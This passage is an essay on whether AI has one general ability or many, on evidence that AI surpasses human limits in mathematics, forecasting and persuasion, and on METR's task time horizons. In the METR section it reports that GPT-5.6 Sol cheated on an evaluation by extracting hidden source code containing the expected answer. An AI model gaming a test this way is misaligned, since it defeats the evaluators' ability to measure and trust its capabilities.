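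If AI has many separate abilities, it could still surpass people at most tasks, but developers would have to pay for every improvement, and progress would slow if investment slowed.

### Measuring abilities separately

Correlations don't measure how high the scores are. If every new model improved by the same amount at proofs and at office work, the two would be perfectly correlated, even if models were far better than people at proofs and far worse at office work. A profile, which measures each ability separately, would show the difference.

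*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) builds profiles with a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). The method rates what a question demands on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of the questions.

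A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the task demands 4, a shortfall that can't be seen in an average score.

The 15 models, the newest from around the start of 2025, had different relative strengths. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Training to reason at length raised logical and quantitative ability even in quite small models, and seemed to help with understanding other minds, though few questions tested this. Developers can therefore raise some abilities much more than others, which would be impossible if models had only one general ability. However, the study could not have found that there is only one, because the researchers chose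 the 18 scales in advance.

The profiles help predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to do this from the demand levels. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program assigned the first a higher chance of being answered correctly about 84% of the time. It also did better than the alternatives on kinds of task it had not been trained on. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026).

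Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compared models with people directly. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education, and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities. Ten areas count for up to 10 points each:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
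|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The rise from 27 to 57 fits general progress, since six areas improved by two points or more. But the gains were very uneven. The mathematics score reached the maximum, while the score for learning something and remembering it in a later session stayed at zero. A general factor calculated from the usual benchmarks could not show this weakness, because those benchmarks hardly test that ability.

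The total depends on the choice to weight all ten areas equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that points for speed can make up for having no lasting memory, and doubts that a system without such memory is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the ordinary average. A strict alternative, multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero because each scored zero in at least one area. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skill and specialised professional knowledge, so even a score of 100 would not mean that AI had surpassed people at most jobs.

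### GPT-6 Astra and the dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted one.

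The strongest evidence for their view was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games with unexplained rules. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, built it to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which is how Chollet defines intelligence. A player has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had found earlier in the year that two leading models scored below 0.5%.

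ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two very different results for Astra, which come from two test set-ups. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much working the model does before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The set-ups differ in what stays in Astra's memory. Before each action, the model produces reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders. The standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, discards this reasoning between requests and leaves Astra with only the notes it wrote. OpenAI's set-up keeps the reasoning and condenses the older parts when it gets too long. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort, as Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's set-up and no reasoning effort than with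 the standard set-up and maximum effort.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model had to work out each game afresh at every move and could no longer see its earliest moves as the game went on. When OpenAI fixed both problems, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

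Both results are legitimate. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies, while OpenAI's is closer to what its customers use and to the conditions for the human players, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard set-up too.

Heavy optimisation of prompts is not a good explanation of the gap on ARC-AGI-3, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to it. The two settings are general, OpenAI also uses them in its products, and they contain no hints about the games. A better criticism is that, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard set-up. With both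 models on that set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

With OpenAI's set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. Astra's result weakens Chollet's objection that AI only gains skill from data, at least for games of this kind. But ARC Prize had warned from the start that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning for Astra. Unlike most human work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

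Astra's other scores varied widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office work. Shepard and Salimans (2026) based the tasks in *AutomationBench* on real business routines. One task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. The agent has to find the right commands, follow a policy document and enter correct data in each. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a program then checks the final records for changes the agent should have made and changes it should not have made.

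In the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, one capability can produce both of Astra's percentages if AutomationBench is harder for AI than FrontierMath, so the two scores alone don't prove that Astra has separate abilities. With a slope of 4 for each test, a difference in difficulty of about one unit would explain the gap. But a test that is harder for AI is not necessarily harder for people. Very few people could solve even one of the FrontierMath problems, while office staff do work like AutomationBench's every day. Nobody seems to have published a human score for AutomationBench, so the size of this contrast is a guess, but it is probably large.

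Comparisons between models are better evidence about separate abilities, because if AI had a single general ability, the same model should win on every test. In OpenAI's table, Astra beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath and AutomationBench but loses to it on Humanity's Last Exam, by 57.2% to 65.0%. Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash almost ties with Astra on one coding test, DeepSWE, at 73.8% to 74.1%, but scores 19.1% to Astra's 57.9% on another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, so even coding does not seem to be a single skill. Astra also scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, after what OpenAI describes as targeted training for professional work, so that gain may have little to do with general ability.

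Whether Astra is AGI then depends on the definition. It learns new games as efficiently as people do when it has a memory of its own reasoning. To meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, it would also need to store what it learns. Astra can keep notes during long coding projects and search its earlier work, but Reynolds regards such outside records as a way to fake a lasting memory. An employer might not care about the difference if the notes were good enough.

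The dispute also mixed up the abilities of different systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model produced the proof, and that OpenAI used Astra only to convert the proof into a computer-checkable form and verify it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but not of what Astra could do alone.

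### An experiment on transfer

More benchmark scores cannot easily decide between the deep and contingent worlds, because developers keep improving everything at once. An experiment could separate them. Researchers would choose thirty kinds of work at random from a list of occupations, make thirty copies of one model, and give each copy the same amount of extra training on one kind of work. They would then test every copy on all thirty. All the copies would have the same size and date, so neither could explain the results. For each copy, the researchers would calculate

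$$T = \frac{\text{average gain on the other 29 kinds of work}}{\text{gain on the kind it trained on}}$$

The researchers would measure gains on a common scale, since ten percentage points on an easy test are not the same improvement as ten on a hard one. They would also subtract the gains of a copy of the model trained on the same amount of unrelated text. If $T$ were close to 1, training on bookkeeping would help with nursing records and joke-writing nearly as much as with bookkeeping, and the case for one general ability would be very strong. If it were close to 0, developers would have to train models for each task separately. A value in between could mean that abilities come in groups, in which case training on bookkeeping would help with scheduling but not with joke-writing. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with larger models, because transfer may increase with size.

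As a cheaper test, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models were not trained on and checking whether the general factor predicts their scores. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, and benchmarks on which leading models score poorly get the most attention. Researchers could reduce the second problem by choosing the tasks before testing any model and publishing every result.

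## Whether human ability is a limit for AI

Even a model with one very general ability might stop improving at about human level if everything it learns comes from people. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting what a person wrote next. If people get a certain kind of question wrong 40% of the time, the best predictor of their answers will give the wrong answer a 40% probability. Similarly, a model that perfectly predicted weak chess players' moves would play like a weak chess player.

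In a simple setting, this objection is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, imagine $k$ experts who answer the same questions equally often, and a model that learns from all of them. If training goes perfectly, each answer the model gives is like the answer of an expert picked at random. If $R(f_i)$ is the average score of expert $i$, the model's average score is

$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

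An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so the model can't beat the best expert.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Scientists can report the result of an experiment after observing it, but a model that predicts the result has to work it out. Pretraining therefore has no built-in stopping point at human level. In practice, though, other ways of lowering a model's loss may be much easier than learning to predict experiments.

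Developers have better-tested ways to get AI past human level. They can pool what many people know, train a system by having it play against itself, or reward answers that a program can verify as correct.

### Pooling many people's answers

Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

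$$0.6^3 + 3\times 0.6^2\times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one of the three advisers. With 101 such advisers, it would be right about 98% of the time. But voting doesn't help if the advisers all make the same mistakes, and if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

A language model can take a vote of this kind because it has learned from many people. When it writes, software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives option $y$ the probability $p(y)$, then at temperature $\tau$ the software picks it with probability

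$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are unchanged and the theorem applies. At lower temperatures, the software favours the most likely option more strongly. If there are two possible answers and one has a 60% probability, that probability rises to 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 98% at 0.1. Near zero, the model almost always gives the answer that most of its sources would have given.

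Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a certain rating. The models were not given a board or the rules. They then rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three of its weaker settings, counting a game as lost if the model produced no legal move in five tries.

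At a temperature near zero, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 played at about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. The first gain was large, since a player rated 450 points above another can expect to score roughly 93% against them. That gain came mostly from avoiding blunders. Lowering the temperature improved the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

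A third model, trained on the games of players rated up to 1500, did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of these stronger players. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The 1500-rated players lack knowledge, and a vote can't supply knowledge that hardly any of the voters have. The experiment only raised weak play to an ordinary level, far below that of the best people, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

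Pooling answers can work even when most people are wrong, as long as they make different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an invented world of fictional people and places, and 100 simulated experts who each got only 20% of the facts right. A model trained on what these experts wrote got over 80% right. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, so the right answer was usually still the most common.

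Real people often share misconceptions, and then a model has to learn whom to believe. Abreu and colleagues worked out when this is possible. For two experts, $a$ and $b$, let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be how well each would answer a question, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ the share of the writing on that question that comes from each. The model can beat both experts only if, averaged over all questions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

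In other words, each expert has to write more about the questions they know better. This is probably true of tax law, because few people write about it for pleasure, but it may well be false of dieting.

A model can also combine facts from different sources. If one writer names the composer of a symphony and another records where that composer was born, a model trained on both may be able to give the birthplace of the symphony's composer. These forms of pooling explain why a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, which almost no single person can do, but they do not explain how AI could beat the best specialist in a single field by a wide margin.

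### Self-play

Game-playing programs surpassed human players by learning from games against themselves. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had started by learning from human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began by playing random moves. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

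AlphaGo Zero's neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability $p_a$ for each possible move $a$, and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before moving, the program looks ahead through thousands of likely continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Let $\pi_a$ be the share of the search that went to move $a$, and $z$ the final result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, training lowers

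$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The first term trains the network to judge positions, and the second trains it to predict, without searching, the move that a search found. The next search then starts from better predictions and finds even better moves. The second term has the same form as a language model's loss, except that the network copies a player slightly better than itself instead of a person.

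DeepMind also trained a network similar to AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it played worse. This is the clearest evidence that copying people and playing well are different goals, and that the objection from imitation applies only to copying. In late 2017, DeepMind used AlphaGo Zero's method for chess and the Japanese game shogi in AlphaZero, which played chess far better than the program Stockfish.

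Self-play needs rules that a computer can simulate and a result that nobody disputes. Few tasks outside games have both.

### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards does not need an opponent. It can take a model past human level because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems that nobody had solved when Epoch posed them, along with programs that check proposed solutions. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A program can test a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. The reward for a correct grid would not depend on whether a person could have found it.

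The model does have to succeed occasionally, since training can only reinforce attempts that worked. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries, on average, has a 63% chance of getting at least one success to learn from in 1,000 tries. If it succeeds only once in a billion, the chance is about one in a million. Developers therefore need problems of graded difficulty, so that there are always some the model can only just solve.

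This training could take a model past human ability even if it only makes the model reliable at things it could already do by luck. Some of those lucky successes may be beyond what people can do, and a model that has become reliable at one level will have some lucky successes at the next.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics has provided the strongest test, because a proof checker can confirm an answer that no person has found. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the change in AI's mathematical ability to July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is a contest for school students, and its problems have known answers. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a research problem by disproving a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points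 in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed for decades that a square grid was close to the best arrangement for producing such pairs, and the model proved that much better ones exist.

That October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems its model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were complete solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The paper's very rough estimate is that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computation. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs. None of the three had been through a proof checker.

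*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. A company's own list of successes, by contrast, could consist of problems that nobody had cared about. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during this wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

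People helped AI produce some of these results. djbinder credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with internal Claude models. Counterexamples, which can be found by searching through cases, made up about a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

OpenAI's model made no progress on over 90% of the open problems it tried, but its 9% success rate is still superhuman for that task because people had failed to solve any of them. People might still have solved these problems eventually, so the case for superhuman ability depends on the model's success rate, since mathematicians had been working on many of the problems for decades.

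The solutions also draw heavily on human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative. They seem to combine knowledge in the way Abreu and colleagues describe, but to go much further than the researchers' experiment with fictional facts.

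### The exponent of matrix multiplication

One of these results concerns matrix multiplication, which computers do constantly, including whenever they run a neural network. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The usual method for multiplying two matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns combines each row of the first with each column of the second. The answer has $n^2$ entries and each takes $n$ multiplications, so the method takes $n^3$ in total.

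In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be treated as a two-by-two grid of smaller matrices, and each of those as a grid of still smaller ones, so the saving compounds and multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes about $n^{2.81}$ multiplications. Researchers then spent over fifty years lowering this exponent. It can't be below 2, because any method has to produce all $n^2$ entries of the answer, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.

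| Method | Exponent | Growth in work when $n$ doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Row by column | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | 2.371 | 5.17 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |
| Lowest value that seemed possible | 2 | 4 times |

OpenAI's October method lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4 (2.25). Several outside mathematicians have since proved this bound with their own arguments, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out the method explicitly. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

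Maier (2026) outlines the proof by contradiction in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a method had an exponent below 9/4, it could be used repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate proof shows that such networks can't be smaller than a certain size, so the faster method can't exist. The result also gives a minimum for each size of matrix. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes at least $10{,}000^{9/4}/2$, or 500 million, multiplications and divisions, while the usual method takes a trillion multiplications.

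The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the value than by the proof that nothing lower was possible. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. Bill Gasarch, another specialist, had thought in October that 2.25 might be the final answer, but he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

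This result is hard to explain as a majority vote. Many experts whose papers a model would have learned from expected the answer to be 2, so a system that only averaged their opinions would probably have produced 2.

The proof covers calculations built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Computational Complexity notes that the question is still open for circuits that work on individual bits. The new method will not speed up ordinary computing because its advantage appears only for extremely large matrices.

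### Tasks with a ceiling

The 9/4 theorem limits every possible intelligence, because nothing can multiply matrices with fewer operations than it allows. People had reached 2.371, still some way above that limit, so AI had room to do better.

People can already play noughts and crosses as well as possible. Two careful players always draw, so no machine could beat a careful ten-year-old. No machine could predict the toss of a fair coin more than half the time, either. Chess also has a limit, since perfect play must exist, but people are far below it, because programs easily beat the world champion.

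A limit on a task prevents AI from surpassing people only if people are already close to that limit. If the best people still improve when they have more time or better tools, that suggests they are not close. An extra hour to think helps a chess player but not a noughts and crosses player. Many real tasks, such as forecasting world events and persuasion, are harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at either of these two.

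### Forecasting contests

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. The summer Cup ended in September with AI systems in the top two places, the first time an AI had won the Cup.

Luck matters a great deal in any single Cup, so the repeated comparison between Metaculus's bots and its professional forecasters is more informative. Wilson gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals in each round, where zero would be a tie:

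| Round | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Two near-ties in a row could mean that both teams have reached the limit set by chance, or that the bots are passing the professionals and will soon be well ahead. The summer result is too imprecise to show which. If the teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would arise about 93% of the time, which implies a standard error of roughly three points. The bots' true position could therefore be anywhere from six points behind to six points ahead. If the gap stays near zero in later rounds while the models get much stronger at other things, that will be good evidence for a limit.

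In the same data, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Adding forecasters to a team helps only if they are good enough and make different mistakes, and many of the bots may share mistakes because they use the same few language models.

ForecastBench, which gives forecasters the current prediction market price for some of its questions, provides some evidence for a limit. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that, by August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had scored worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none had clearly beaten it. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecaster median came closest. A market price pools the judgement of many traders with money at stake, so it may contain nearly everything anyone could know. However, a small advantage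 over the market would take a great many questions to detect.

Nobody can find out how predictable a real political event was, because it happens only once. In a game, researchers can replay a saved position many times and see how often each outcome occurs. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations, to test how well AI handles questions about cause and effect. The same set-up could also measure how good a forecast can be. If an alliance collapses in 70% of replays, the best possible forecast is 70%, and researchers can see how close the best people and the best AI come to it.

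### Persuasion experiments

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. Most of the persuasion experiments from 2025 and 2026 test something easier.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined the results of earlier studies and concluded that models can match human persuaders. The results varied considerably between studies. The choice of model, conversation design and subject together accounted for about 82% of this variation, but with so few studies, three factors could fit almost any pattern. The human persuaders in such comparisons may also not be trying very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore gave human persuaders a financial incentive to succeed, and models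 could still be more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the most demanding comparison so far. Participants first rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a live typed conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public (132 people) to elite debaters. The top four in each group of skilled persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters later returned for about eight hours of extra coaching, including feedback on how persuasive they had been. The AI, instructed to persuade by supplying information, was more persuasive than the experts.

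This result is good evidence that expert human ability is not a limit for AI in typed conversations about policy. Typing suits AI, which can produce a page of relevant facts in seconds, but a debater in a room can use voice and timing and respond to the listener's expression. A listener also gives up nothing by changing an opinion about policy, so the result doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction.

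Models may persuade differently from skilled people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which a person or OpenAI's o3 tried to steer someone towards a particular policy. Some persuaders knew what the other person valued, and others had to find out. The paper concludes that models can persuade without planning around another person's mind. The researchers had to exclude 229 of the 413 conversations, mostly because the person being persuaded had not started from the choice the experiment required, so the evidence is fairly thin.

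Nobody knows how much more persuasive AI could be than the best human persuader. The limit depends on the listener, and someone with good reasons for a belief may not be swayed by any argument. Researchers could look for a limit by testing a series of stronger models on the same kind of listener, who would have to give up something real if persuaded, such as part of a payment. If the stronger models did no better than the weaker ones, that would suggest that extra ability stops helping in persuasion, as it does in noughts and crosses, much earlier than it does in chess.

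### Where nobody can check the answer

Much human work has no proof checker, final score or later event to show who was right. Experts can disagree about whether a programme of study, a legal strategy or a novel is good. Developers can still use human ratings as the reward, but then the model learns what raters approve of and isn't rewarded for improvements they fail to notice.

That sets the limit at what people can judge, which is often well above what they can do. Most people can recognise a good meal without being able to cook it. Readers have preferred some AI prose to the work of trained writers. Training on problems with checkable answers may also help, since it seems to have made models better at explaining jokes, though how far such gains extend is unknown.

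Success is also hard to measure. If a model understood the causes of a war better than any historian, it would sometimes disagree with all of them, and historians marking its essay might count those disagreements as errors. A partial solution is to use answers that exist but are still secret. For example, before a government opens a sealed archive, researchers could ask historians and models what the documents will show, then check their predictions against the documents. This would test judgements that experts normally can't check, but only those that documents could confirm or refute.

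Part of mathematics can't be checked either. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it explains anything or answers a question worth asking. Aaronson thinks it may take years to understand the new proofs. People posed the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, so these results don't show whether AI could choose better problems than mathematicians do.

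## Whether progress extends to long, varied and physical work

In 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that had defeated the best mathematicians for decades, but each was a single, precisely stated problem. Most paid work is more varied and less clearly defined. An accountant who closes a company's books spends days moving between spreadsheets and phone calls, and has to decide which discrepancies matter. A plumber's work is also physical. If AI's progress stopped at clearly defined tasks on a computer, people would still do most of the world's work better than AI.

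### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea because a benchmark score of, say, 60% is a poor guide to what a system could do at work.

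METR first pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human time:

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_{10} h - \log_{10} t)\big)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $\beta$ is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%.

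METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are self-contained and can be scored by a program. The people METR times have about five years' experience on average but have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

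An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than they do. That success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

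METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. Code that passes every automatic test can still be too poor for colleagues to accept.

### METR's figures up to November 2026

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
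| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, or far more |

The figures became much less certain as they grew. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR had few very long tasks, and had often estimated how long those take humans instead of measuring it. In May it added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

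GPT-5.6 Sol presented a different problem because it cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Anthropic also let METR test its newest model,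 Claude Mythos 5.2, before release. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

In September, Huxiu reported that Astra could work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. The 12-hour figure may actually describe Opus 4.6, because it matches METR's figure for that model and the later report says Astra can work for a working week.

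However, a fall of that size would not be surprising. On METR's curve, moving from 50% to 80% success divides the horizon by $10^{1.39/\beta}$. The fall from 12 hours to 70 minutes is a factor of about ten, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.4. An employer who needs an 80% success rate should therefore expect to hand over much shorter tasks than the 50% horizon suggests. METR hasn't reported a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

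### How far to trust the trend

METR's critics have found more wrong with the individual horizons than with their rate of growth. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If METR's professionals were all unusually fast or slow, each horizon could be wrong by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves their growth rate unchanged. An error that affected only long tasks could make the doubling time wrong too, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best professionals, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

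Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early growth was easier to achieve than the growth since o3, which already had a horizon of 110 minutes.

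### Extrapolating to a month of work

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. To get from a horizon of one hour, which models reached in early 2025, to one of 167 hours takes

$$\log_2 167 \approx 7.4 \text{ doublings}$$

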